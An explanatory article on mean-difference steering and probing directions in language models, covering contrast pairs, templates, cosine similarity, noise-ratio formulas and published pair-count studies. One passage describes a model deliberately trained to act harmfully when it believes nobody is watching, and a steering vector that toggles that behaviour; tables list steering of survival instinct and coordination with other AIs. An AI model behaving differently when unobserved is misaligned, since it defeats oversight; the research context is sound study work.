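# How many contrast pairs and prompt templates a stable mean-difference direction needs

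## Contrast pairs, templates and the averaged direction

A mean-difference direction is an estimate of how a language model's internal numbers encode a concept, such as honesty, refusal or a formal tone. Researchers run the model on many pairs of texts that differ in the concept, subtract the numbers for one text from those for the other, and average the differences. They use the average to detect the concept in new text or to push the model's output towards it. The method needs no retraining, and it is cheap when a language model writes the texts. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) generated 2,000 matched stories for each of 1,036 concepts at about 48 US cents per concept. It is therefore easy to produce many pairs, but less obvious how many the average needs and how much their wording has to vary.

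### Activations and difference vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token position has a list of numbers, called an *activation*, which later layers use and add to. Llama 2-7B-Chat, which recurs in this literature, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations. The experimenter has to pick a layer and a position. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, recorded the activation at layer 13, at the token where the model's answer appears. Scherbakov and colleagues instead averaged activations over all of a story's tokens after the first 50.

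A *contrast pair* is two texts that differ in the target concept and in as little else as possible. One of Braun's pairs concerns a preference for quick rewards. Both texts contain the same question, whether the model would rather have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, with the options listed as A and B. The texts are identical except for the last character, which is the letter for the immediate 10 dollars in the positive member of the pair and the letter for the delayed 100 dollars in the negative member.

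Even this pair differs in something besides the concept, since one text ends in B and the other in A. Less closely matched pairs differ in more ways. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) note that the two sides often differ in features such as length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing, and warn that the resulting direction may encode these differences.

Write $h(x)$ for the activation on text $x$ at the chosen layer and position. The *difference vector* of pair $i$ is the positive activation minus the negative one, and the mean over $n$ pairs is

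$$d_i = h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-), \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i .$$

The *mean-difference direction* is the direction of $\bar d$, regardless of its length. Activation Addition, an early method, used a single contrast pair, while its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages over hundreds.

If every positive text has exactly one negative partner, $\bar d$ also equals the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones, as *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes. Shuffling the partners therefore doesn't change $\bar d$, but it does change the individual $d_i$ and any measure of how well the pairs agree. That is a good reason to keep the pairs matched, because the scatter of the $d_i$ determines how many pairs a stable average needs.

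Why take the mean at all? Suppose we want one vector $v$ which, added to each negative activation, lands as close as possible to its positive partner. The average squared miss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert d_i - v\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert d_i - \bar d\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar d - v\rVert^2 .$$

Only the last term depends on $v$, and it vanishes when $v = \bar d$. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove the corresponding result for a whole population of pairs. The guarantee applies only to that population. If every pair uses the same wording, the mean is the best single vector for that wording, but the theorem doesn't cover other wordings.

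### Steering and probing

*Steering* means adding the direction to the model's activations while it generates text. At the chosen layer, $h$ becomes $h + \alpha \bar d$, where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers call $\bar d$ used this way a *steering vector*. With a direction for formal tone, a positive $\alpha$ should make the output more formal and a negative one should make it more casual.

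*Probing* leaves the output alone and takes a reading. It projects an activation onto the direction,

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{h \cdot \bar d}{\lVert \bar d \rVert},$$

which gives one number per activation. A higher number should mean a more formal text.

Formal tone is a realistic example. Scherbakov and colleagues' collection includes the contrast "Formality vs casualness", and when they searched real chats and web pages, it was among the contrasts for which they found the most genuine examples. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) steers formality across nine languages, using components from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations into separate features) instead of a mean difference.

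A direction can be good for steering and poor for detection, or the reverse. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares several kinds of direction as concept detectors on 11 tasks, and reports that directions from one fine-tuning method, ReFT, were unreliable detectors even though fine-tuning steers strongly. Those weren't mean-difference directions, but any claim that a mean-difference direction works should also specify the use.

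### Templates and topics

Most contrast pairs come from filling the gap in a reusable wording, the *template*, with a *topic*. The grid below has three templates and four topics for the concept "formal tone". The two options in square brackets make the positive and negative members of each pair.

| Template | 1: a late parcel | 2: a broken boiler | 3: a job interview | 4: a school trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
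| **A:** "Write a [formal / casual] email about …" | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
| **B:** "Explain the way a [judge / teenager] would: …" | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
| **C:** "Using [complete, polite sentences / slang and abbreviations], give advice about …" | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |

Pair A1, for instance, contrasts "Write a formal email about a late parcel" with "Write a casual email about a late parcel". Only the topic changes along a row, and only the wording changes down a column.

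The grid holds twelve pairs but only three wordings. With 96 more topics it would hold 300 pairs, still with three wordings. The number of wordings matters because each template adds its own unintended differences. A judge and a teenager differ in formality, but also in age, occupation and familiarity with the law. These other differences enter every difference vector in row B, so averaging over B1 to B4, or over four hundred topics, cannot remove them. Including pairs from rows A and C can dilute them.

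Topics also carry their own associations. A job interview is already a formal occasion, so A3 may give a somewhat different vector from A4. But this difference is confined to one column, and averaging with the other columns reduces its effect.

Real datasets often contain many examples but only one template. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) builds each direction from about 50 pairs, all in one shared template. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) uses 400 widely varied general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness". Half of the prompts open with the same sentence expressing the concept, for example "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and half do not. The difference between the two groups' means plays the same role as one computed from matched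 pairs, although these prompts are not matched.

The number of pairs can also mislead for a simpler reason, which is that near-duplicates inflate the apparent sample size. Wang and colleagues build pairs from lists of clue words and merge any pairs whose positive lists are nearly the same. This and three other rounds of filtering cut 500 raw pairs to about 130. Twelve pairs that combine four topics with three wordings raise a similar concern, because they provide only four samples for averaging out topic and three for averaging out wording.

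Papers use different terms for these things. Braun's "prompt types" are templates in the sense used here, and a "question" or "context" in other papers is usually the topic. "Concept vector" and "feature vector" are common names for the direction.

### Cosine similarity

To say whether two estimates agree, researchers compare their directions with *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

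$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were $(4, 3)$ for row A and $(3, 4)$ for row B. Both vectors have length 5. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding gives $4\times3 + 3\times4 = 24$. Dividing by the product of the lengths gives a cosine of $24/(5\times5) = 0.96$, an angle of about 16 degrees. If row B's average were $(8, 6)$, which points the same way as row A's but is twice as long, the cosine would be 1. It would be 0 for $(-3, 4)$, which is perpendicular to row A's average, and −1 for $(-4, -3)$, which points the opposite way.

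Directions with a high cosine similarity can still be several degrees apart. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, 0.9 to about 26 degrees, and 0.5 to 60 degrees.

Two random directions are often fairly close to each other in two dimensions, but almost never in thousands. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ entries add up to 1, and since all entries have the same distribution, each square averages $1/d$. The typical size of the cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$, the rate given in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). For 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or roughly 0.016, and the cosine exceeds 0.05 in absolute value about once in 700 draws. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang,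 2013) derives the full distribution of these angles.

A cosine of 0.4 between two estimates of the same direction is far above chance, but they are still 66 degrees apart. The estimates share a real signal, and each also contains a lot that the other lacks.

Exceeding the cosine expected by chance is also too weak a test for directions taken from an actual model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extracts vectors of 5,376 numbers for 500 concepts by putting each word into the single template "Tell me about …" and subtracting an average over unrelated words. The cosines between concepts average only 0.032, but their standard deviation is 0.281, about twenty times that of random directions with the same number of dimensions, so two unrelated concepts can easily have a cosine of 0.3. Even a high cosine doesn't prove that two directions represent the same concept. *VIAS* (2026),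 which builds directions for organisational values, warns that different values can produce similar steering vectors.

### Stability, wording and new material

A direction can be "stable" in several senses, which the grid helps to distinguish. It may stop changing as pairs are added. It may stay the same when the wording changes, say from row A to row B. It may also work on new material, such as a fifth topic or a fourth template not used to build it. A direction that is stable in the first sense does not have to be stable in either of the others.

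The reason is that averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair and keeps whatever the pairs have in common. Someone who builds a direction from row A alone, with a thousand topics, can find that two halves of the pairs agree at 0.99 and still know nothing about rows B and C.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports directions for 36 behaviours, each built with seven prompt types. Within one prompt type, the direction was stable, with cosines above 0.99 between repeated samples of 200 to 500 pairs. Directions from different prompt types differed even though the underlying questions were the same, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. These prompt types differ by more than a paraphrase, though. Some append an answer, some prepend an instruction, some include five worked examples, and the token at which the activation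 is recorded can change too.

Milder template changes affect the direction less. Scherbakov and colleagues put the same stories into five prompt formats and found average cosine similarities of about 0.92 to 0.97. But they took activations only from the story tokens, so most of the relevant text was identical in all five formats.

Stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a direction to work on new material. Braun and colleagues computed each direction from 250 pairs, yet steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Those questions came from the same datasets as the pairs, so this wasn't a hard test of transfer.

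Scherbakov and colleagues found the reverse, that a direction can work well as a probe before it is stable. Two directions built from separate sets of eight stories per side agreed at only 0.39 to 0.47, but on unseen stories such directions ranked one showing the concept above one showing its opposite 81% to 93% of the time. With the full thousand stories per side, directions from two separate halves agreed at 0.994 or better. The researchers also left out one language at a time, and the ranking was right more than 99% of the time in the language left out.

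## One pair against an average over hundreds

Activation Addition uses a single contrast pair and Contrastive Activation Addition averages over hundreds, and both can change what a language model writes. It is hard to tell how much the extra pairs contributed, because the methods also differ in prompt format, where they add the vector, and how the researchers picked their pairs.

### Activation Addition

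Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced Activation Addition, which needs two prompts and no training. To make a model's output more loving, for instance:

1. Write a positive and a negative prompt, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter a chosen layer, at every token position.
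3. Subtract the negative activations from the positive ones, position by position.
4. Multiply the result by a number called the injection coefficient, usually below 15.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as the chosen layer, add the result to the activations at the front of the prompt, and let the model carry on from there.

In one test, the models had to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. On a random sample of 1,000 reviews, the "Love" minus "Hate" vector raised Llama 3's success rate at turning negative reviews positive from 42% to 67%. The success rate at turning positive reviews negative rose from 14% to 27%. The text became less fluent in both cases. Still, a single subtraction between two one-word prompts produced a vector that worked on many reviews that look nothing like those prompts.

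This pair was hand-picked, though. Turner and colleagues write that they iterated over contrast pairs to get their showcase examples to work, although they found several striking ones within the first hour. They also searched over layers and coefficients, and printed the best of three completions for each example. Choosing the best of several pairs uses information from all of them, even if only one ends up in the vector, so we should expect a pair drawn at random from a dataset to do worse.

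The choice of negative prompt can matter as much as the positive one. On the prompt "I hate you because", "Love" minus "Hate" had a useful effect but "Love" minus an empty prompt did not, plausibly because subtracting an empty prompt leaves in everything "Love" and "Hate" have in common, such as being short words for strong emotions. This is a single example, and the negative prompt doesn't always need to match the positive one closely. When GPT-2-XL (an older and much smaller model) was steered with "weddings" minus a blank at the best layer, more than 90% of its completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

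### Contrastive Activation Addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the hand-picked pair with a dataset. Their method works as follows:

1. Turn every question in a multiple-choice dataset into a contrast pair like Braun's, about 10 dollars now or 100 dollars later, by appending one answer letter or the other.
2. Take each pair's difference vector at the answer letter, and average over the dataset.
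3. While the model writes its reply, add the average, times a multiplier, at every token position after the user's prompt.

Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 such pairs per behaviour and tested each vector on 50 held-out questions. The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, with the vector subtracted, absent or added.

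| Behaviour | Pairs | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 290 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 360 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Myopic reward (preferring quick rewards) | 950 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
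| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Corrigibility had the fewest pairs and the largest gap in score between subtracting and adding the direction, 0.38. Sycophancy had 1,000 pairs and a gap of 0.04, and its score fell whether the researchers added or subtracted the direction. Comparing different behaviours isn't a controlled test, but at these sizes the choice of behaviour matters more than a few hundred extra pairs.

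Panickssery and colleagues argue that using hundreds of diverse pairs reduces noise in the vector and makes it encode the behaviour more precisely. This is sensible, but they didn't test it by varying the number of pairs. They had little reason to use fewer, since building a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

### What one subtraction cancels

Suppose the context of pair $i$, such as its question, contributes an amount $b_i$ to both members. The positive member also contains whatever the change of answer adds. We can split that addition into a part $v$ that is the same in every pair and a part $e_i$ that is peculiar to this pair:

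$$h(x_i^-) = b_i, \qquad h(x_i^+) = b_i + v + e_i .$$

Subtracting gives $d_i = v + e_i$. The term $b_i$ has gone completely, however large it was, and it took only one pair. Averaging over $n$ pairs then gives

$$\bar d = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i .$$

The $e_i$ average to zero over the whole population of pairs, because any nonzero average would be part of $v$. Using more pairs therefore shrinks the last term but doesn't change $v$, which includes the concept and any unintended difference that every pair shares.

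Suppose each activation has two numbers. A question about parcels gives (2, 7) for the negative member of the pair and (3, 10) for the positive one, and a question about interviews gives (5, 1) and (6, −2). Subtraction removes the large difference between the two questions' activations and leaves (1, 3) for parcels and (1, −3) for interviews. Each of these difference vectors is about 72 degrees away from their average, (1, 0). Averaging is the only remedy, because the effect of switching from the negative to the positive answer depends on the question, and no improvement in the subtraction would change that.

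Multiple-choice pairs contain both kinds of context. The model reads from left to right, so every activation before the answer letter is the same in both texts. At the letter, the question still affects both activations, but it cancels in the difference if it contributes equally to each. The letters also stand for particular answers, 10 dollars and 100 dollars in Braun's pair, so the difference vector may contain something about amounts of money as well as impatience. A pair about cake now or cake later would add something about cake instead. These pair-specific parts are the $e_i$, and their contribution shrinks in the average over many pairs.

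Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always separate activations by whether the answer letter was A or B. A single pair in which A is the impatient answer gives "impatience plus A minus B". If B is the impatient answer in the next pair, that pair gives "impatience plus B minus A", and the letters cancel when the two are averaged. If A were the impatient answer in every pair, the difference between the letters would remain in $v$ however many pairs were averaged.

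### Varying the number of pairs

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, varied the number of contrast pairs. They used the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions on personality traits, political bias, honesty, power seeking and similar behaviours. They measured steering as the change in the percentage of test questions on which the model gave the answer that matched the behaviour. The test questions came from the same dataset as the pairs.

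The researchers first built vectors from 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the training questions. The results were almost identical, but even the smallest of these sets contained 160 pairs. They then tried smaller sets, with sizes from the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), and tested each at a range of steering strengths. The curves of effect against strength began to coincide at around 80 samples according to the paper's abstract, and at around 100 according to its main text. The Fibonacci numbers in that region are 55, 89 and 144, which are too far apart to tell 80 from 100, so the threshold can only be estimated as somewhere around a hundred.

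Even that figure is approximate, for two reasons. First, Hao and colleagues averaged the curves over all the behaviours, but the peak effect varied between behaviours with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Second, they point out that if a model already gives the honest answer 95% of the time, steering can add at most 5 points. Near that ceiling, a better vector can't improve the score much, so the curve may flatten before the direction has settled. In Braun's cosine measurements, most datasets had passed 0.9 but not necessarily 0.95 by 100 samples, which suggests that the direction is still moving somewhat at this size.

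Hao and colleagues also checked how much the vectors damage the model. They steered it at strength +2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and compared its score with the unsteered model's. Negative numbers mean the steered model scored lower.

| Samples in the vector | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 2 | −8.9% | −31.6% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 5 | +3.2% | −9.0% |
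| 8 | +3.3% | −12.4% |
| 13 | +3.6% | −9.3% |
| 21 | +2.1% | −13.8% |
| 34 | +3.4% | −8.4% |
| 55 | +3.2% | −7.4% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

One sample gives terrible results, two give much better ones, and five give nearly all of the improvement. After that, the 8B model stays between +2.1% and +3.7%, while the 70B model moves between −7.4% and −13.8% with no clear trend. I wouldn't read much into the 8B model's small gains. The researchers measured them on MMLU's development split, which has only five questions per subject, so 3% is fewer than ten questions.

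The damage levels off at about five samples, while the steering effect levels off only at about a hundred. Someone who measured only general knowledge would therefore stop collecting pairs far too early. The number of pairs needed depends on what the vector will be used for.

### Is it really the number?

Hao and colleagues also compared their averages with single-pair vectors, which they label "ActAdd" after Activation Addition. These moved the 8B model's multiple-choice answers poorly and did somewhat better in the 70B model. Each ActAdd pair consisted of two general descriptions, for example an instruction to maximise control over decisions and an instruction to defer to humans. The ActAdd vectors therefore differ from the averages both in the number of pairs (one rather than hundreds) and in the kind of text (general descriptions rather than multiple-choice questions), so we can't tell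 from this comparison which difference caused the poor result. Hao and colleagues attribute it to the data, concluding that a vector works on the distribution it came from.

The Fibonacci sweep is the better comparison, because its single-sample vectors come from the same multiple-choice data as the larger averages. But the length of the vector also changes with the number of samples. In the parcel example, the two difference vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) each have length 3.2, and their average has length 1. With a multiplier of 2, the single-pair vector moves the activation by 6.3 and the average moves it by 2. Both push by 2 along the useful first coordinate, and the rest of the single-pair vector's push is in a direction unrelated to the concept. In general, a vector averaged over fewer samples tends to be longer, so a fixed multiplier moves the activation further.

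Hao and colleagues' steering formula multiplies the raw mean difference by the steering strength, without first rescaling the vectors to the same length. They leave the best ratio between the vector's length and the activation's length to future work. The losses of 30.7% and 60.0% therefore reflect a noisier direction and probably also stronger steering, in unknown proportions. Rerunning the MMLU test with vectors of equal length would separate the two effects.

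The steering curves have a milder version of the same problem. Doubling a vector's length has the same effect as doubling the steering strength, so a longer vector compresses its curve horizontally. The curves for 5 and 89 samples could therefore differ even if the directions were equally good. Sweeping over strengths helps because it allows each vector to be compared at its own best strength, but whether whole curves coincide still depends on both length and direction.

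*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) provides independent evidence that this matters in practice. Bas and Novak built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and varied the number of examples. As they added examples, the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank, yet steering improved. For a "vegan" persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low multipliers, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving as the multiplier rose and broke the model's output only at higher values. Small-sample vectors that were simply longer would produce this pattern, but better directions from the larger datasets could too. A long vector isn't a sign of quality either, since the size of the separation had essentially no correlation with how well steering worked across the 50 behaviours (r = −0.045).

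The answer letters may also add to the damage. A vector from one multiple-choice pair contains the full difference between A and B, and the model answers MMLU questions with a letter too, so the vector could lower the score just by making the model prefer one letter. If the dataset balances its letters, a second pair has a good chance of cancelling this preference, which would fit the sharp recovery between one sample and two. Nobody has tested this explanation on these vectors, but it would be easy to do by counting which letters the steered model picks.

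Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models better resist damage from steering, and their coherence ratings support this. On MMLU, however, the 70B model's score fell more than the 8B model's at every sample size. The lack of normalisation may also explain this discrepancy, because strength +2 may not push two models equally hard if their activations and difference vectors have different lengths.

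Panickssery and colleagues saw much less damage in their own MMLU test. With vectors from hundreds of pairs at multipliers of +1 and −1, the average probability of the correct answer stayed between 0.57 and 0.65, compared with 0.63 without steering. They had rescaled their vectors to a common size across behaviours and used a smaller multiplier and an easier version of the test, with two options per question. The result is consistent with averaged vectors doing little harm at moderate strength, but it doesn't show how a single pair would have done under the same conditions. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* scales every direction to length 1, so a given multiplier produces a change of the same size for every vector.

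### New kinds of question

A hundred pairs were enough for Hao and colleagues' multiple-choice test, but the same kind of vector failed on questions in other formats. To test those formats, they had the language model DeepSeek R1 write 540 new questions on nine of the behaviours. Half asked the steered model to choose between two options in ordinary prose, and half were open-ended, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis. Llama 3 70B graded the replies for the behaviour and for coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two grades.

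On the new questions, neither the averaged vectors nor the single-pair vectors made an obvious difference. The behaviour grade rose slightly between strengths of −2 and +2, which Hao and colleagues call a possible faint signal. As the strength increased, output quality fell more slowly with the averaged vectors than with the single-pair ones.

Panickssery and colleagues also applied vectors from multiple-choice pairs to open-ended questions, and some of them worked. In Llama 2 7B Chat, with GPT-4 grading the replies, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average grade from 2.8 to 4.7, and the vector for myopic reward raised it from 1.7 to 4.4. The refusal vector left the average at 4.6. But for most behaviours they made the open-ended questions by deleting the answer options from held-out multiple-choice questions, which changed the format but kept the style of question. Hao and colleagues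 changed both, which is a harder test.

The results in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) fall between the two. Steering vectors often generalised well to changed prompts, but for several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt made them fail. Hao and colleagues' negative result is also less certain because they didn't check their automatic grader against human judgement on these tasks, and their questions came from a model rather than from users. Even so, the flat curve on familiar questions didn't show the failure, which appeared only in a test on new material.

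### Pair counts in other set-ups

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide another curve, for longer texts, in *VSPO* (Vector-Steered Policy Optimization). In this training method, a model generates answers under different amounts of steering and then learns from the better ones. To build the vector for "expert" as opposed to "elementary" explanations, they had Qwen3-4B solve problems and Claude, a stronger model, rewrite each solution in both styles. They kept 200 pairs in which both versions were correct and a grader agreed that the styles were clearly different.

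Zhang and colleagues then varied the number of pairs and measured how expert the steered model's explanations sounded. In the graph's caption, they write that the score rises rapidly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then begins to saturate, but in the text they put the rapid rise at the first 20 to 50 pairs. The two ranges may reflect different ideas of what counts as levelling off. The higher range fits Hao and colleagues' result quite well. The lower one would suggest that carefully filtered pairs reach most of their effect sooner, which is plausible, since filtering removes pairs with a weak contrast. Both ranges come from testing one behaviour in one small model.

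A pair count from a study of one method is a poor guide for other methods, even when they compute a direction from the same data. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including the mean difference, using 72 contrast pairs for each concept. Yang and colleagues measured data efficiency by dividing each method's improvement with fewer examples by its improvement with the full set, and the methods differed sharply. They also chose one steering strength per method and kept it fixed as they reduced the data, so the results for any method that doesn't rescale its vectors may reflect changes in vector length as well as direction, as in Hao and colleagues' study.

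### Training a vector on one example

A single example can be enough if we train the vector instead of subtracting activations. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a method that starts with one prompt and a target text. The vector is adjusted step by step to make the steered model more likely to produce the target, or less likely if the aim is to suppress it. The model's weights don't change.

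One of their tests used a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions in fictional scenarios when the prompt implied that nobody was watching, and harmless ones otherwise. The best vector came from a single prompt on which the model behaved well. Adding it switched the model to the harmful action on 93% of the prompts where it normally behaved well. Subtracting it switched the model to the harmless action on 83% of the prompts where it normally misbehaved.

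Training a vector on one example can succeed where one subtraction usually gives a noisy result, because training checks the effect on the output at every step and keeps what works. Subtraction copies everything that differs between two texts into the vector, whether or not it affects the output. Because the trained vector has had many rounds of feedback, its "one example" is not the same quantity as "one pair" in Hao and colleagues' sweep. Training is a little like Turner and colleagues' search for a good pair, with an automatic procedure in place of a person trying out words.

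Even with training, however, the results varied widely with the example in a second test, where the researchers trained 24 vectors with the same settings on refusals in the small model Gemma-2-2B-it. They suggest trying each vector on one or two further prompts before relying on it. That worked in a later run on Llama 3.1 8B, where they tuned a single vector by checking its output on a handful of validation prompts.

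The test with the deliberately trained model also shows a limit of averaging. Its creators had earlier tried Contrastive Activation Addition, using only variations on prompts where the model behaved well. Adding their vector made the model choose the harmful action, but so did subtracting it, so they hadn't found a direction that controlled the choice. More pairs of the same kind would have made the estimate steadier, but it would still have been an estimate of the wrong contrast.

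## How fast the direction settles as pairs are added

How fast the average settles depends mainly on how large the pair-specific part of a difference vector is relative to the part that all pairs share. A small batch of pairs is enough to estimate this ratio, and a few short formulas then give the number of pairs needed for any chosen accuracy.

### The noise ratio

As before, write each difference vector as $d_i = v + e_i$, where $v$ is the true mean and $e_i$ is peculiar to the pair. Assume that the pairs are independent, so that one pair's $e_i$ gives no information about another's. The *noise ratio* divides the average squared length of the noise, also known as its total variance, by the squared length of the true mean:

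$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_i\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

In the earlier example with difference vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3), the true mean is (1, 0) and the noise is (0, 3) or (0, −3), so $r = 9$.

When we average $N$ pairs, the noise vectors partly cancel, and the expected squared length of what remains is $1/N$ of its original value. In thousands of dimensions, noise that spreads over many directions is almost perpendicular to $v$, for the same reason that two random directions are almost perpendicular to each other. The average is therefore the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other two sides have lengths $\lVert v\rVert$ and about $\lVert v\rVert\sqrt{r/N}$. This gives

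$$\cos(\bar d, v) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r/N}} .$$

For $r = 9$ and a single pair the formula gives 0.32, which is the angle of 72 degrees from the example. Solving for $N$ gives the number of pairs needed to reach a cosine of $c$ with the true mean:

$$N = r\,\frac{c^2}{1 - c^2} .$$

| Target cosine | Angle | Pairs needed | If r = 1 | If r = 10 | If r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | 1.8 r | 2 | 18 | 53 |
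| 0.90 | 26° | 4.3 r | 4 | 43 | 128 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 9.3 r | 9 | 93 | 278 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 49 r | 49 | 493 | 1,478 |

The last few degrees are expensive. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes more than eleven times as many pairs, whatever the noise ratio.

In a real model we don't know $v$, so we can't measure this cosine. What we can do is build two averages from separate sets of $N$ pairs and compare them. The shared part contributes $\lVert v\rVert^2$ to their dot product, and the two independent noises contribute roughly nothing. Each average has length $\lVert v\rVert\sqrt{1+r/N}$, so the *split-half cosine* is

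$$\cos(\bar d_{\text{first}}, \bar d_{\text{second}}) \approx \frac{1}{1 + r/N} .$$

The split-half cosine, which compares the averages over two halves of the pairs, is about the square of each half's cosine with the true mean, because the errors in the two averages point in unrelated directions. It therefore understates how close each average is to the true mean. If the split-half cosine is 0.81, each half has a cosine of about 0.9 with the true mean. The average over both halves has a cosine of about $\sqrt{2s/(1+s)}$ with the true mean, where $s$ is the split-half cosine, which gives 0.95 in this case.

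*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a comparison of this type for Gemma-2-2B. Steering vectors rebuilt from two random draws of contrastive examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. The formulas don't strictly apply to these vectors because they are built from groups of sparse-autoencoder features. Both draws also came from the same fixed pools, and any examples they share can raise the agreement.

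### The length of the average

The same triangle gives the length of the average:

$$\lVert \bar d\rVert \approx \lVert v\rVert\sqrt{1 + r/N} .$$

As more pairs are averaged, the noise cancels and the length of the mean difference vector shrinks towards $\lVert v\rVert$, the length of the true mean. With a noise ratio of 30, a single difference vector is about 5.6 times as long as the true mean, an average over 10 pairs is twice as long, and an average over 100 pairs is 14% longer.

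This explains why the activation differences that Bas and Novak observed shrank. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) calls such shrinkage consistent with regression to the mean. That fits the formula, because the extra length of a small-sample vector is noise.

The lengths also provide a way to estimate $r$ from a pilot batch of $n$ pairs. Let $A$ be the average squared length of the single difference vectors, and let $B$ be the average dot product between different pairs. $A$ estimates signal plus noise. $B$ estimates the signal alone, because the noises of two different pairs are unrelated. So

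$$r \approx \frac{A - B}{B}, \qquad B = \frac{n\lVert\bar d\rVert^2 - A}{n - 1} .$$

If the individual difference vectors have an average squared length of 32 and their average dot product $B$ is 1, the noise ratio $r$ is 31. When $r$ is large, $B$ is a small average of noisy dot products, so it's worth repeating the estimate on a second batch before relying on it. If $B$ is close to zero or negative, the batch is too small to show a common direction.

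### When the formulas fail

The triangle argument works only if the noise spreads over many directions. The two-number example doesn't meet this condition because all its noise lies along one line. Suppose half of a large population of pairs gives (1, 3) and the other half gives (1, −3), and we draw two pairs at random. Half the time we get one of each, the noise cancels, and the cosine with the true mean is 1. The other half, we get two of the same kind and the cosine stays at 0.32. The average cosine is 0.66, while the formula gives 0.43.

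A single nuisance can dominate the noise in real difference vectors. When the difference between the answer letters A and B is the largest part of that noise, the balance of letters in the sample matters more than the number of pairs. Making A the matching answer in exactly half of the pairs removes this noise, whereas random sampling only reduces it gradually as pairs are added.

The other assumption is that the pairs are independent, and near-duplicate pairs violate it because their noise is similar. The formulas count the peculiarities of a shared template as part of $v$, not as noise. A small $r$ therefore shows that the pairs are consistent with each other, but not that their shared direction represents the concept.

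### Braun's convergence experiment

The most detailed published measurement comes from Braun's thesis. It uses Llama 2-7B-Chat, activations from layer 13, and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour. The contrast pairs are of the kind used in Contrastive Activation Addition. For each behaviour, the procedure was:

1. Take 500 pairs and average all their difference vectors to get a reference direction.
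2. Draw 15 of the 500 pairs at random, average them, and compute the cosine with the reference.
3. Repeat this for 25 random draws and record the mean and standard deviation of the cosines.
4. Do the same for subsets of 30, 45 and so on, up to 150 pairs.

In most datasets, the average cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150 pairs. Braun concluded that about 150 samples are enough for a stable vector in most cases, and used 250 as the default in the other experiments. The datasets converged at notably different rates, though, so these thresholds may not hold for a particular behaviour.

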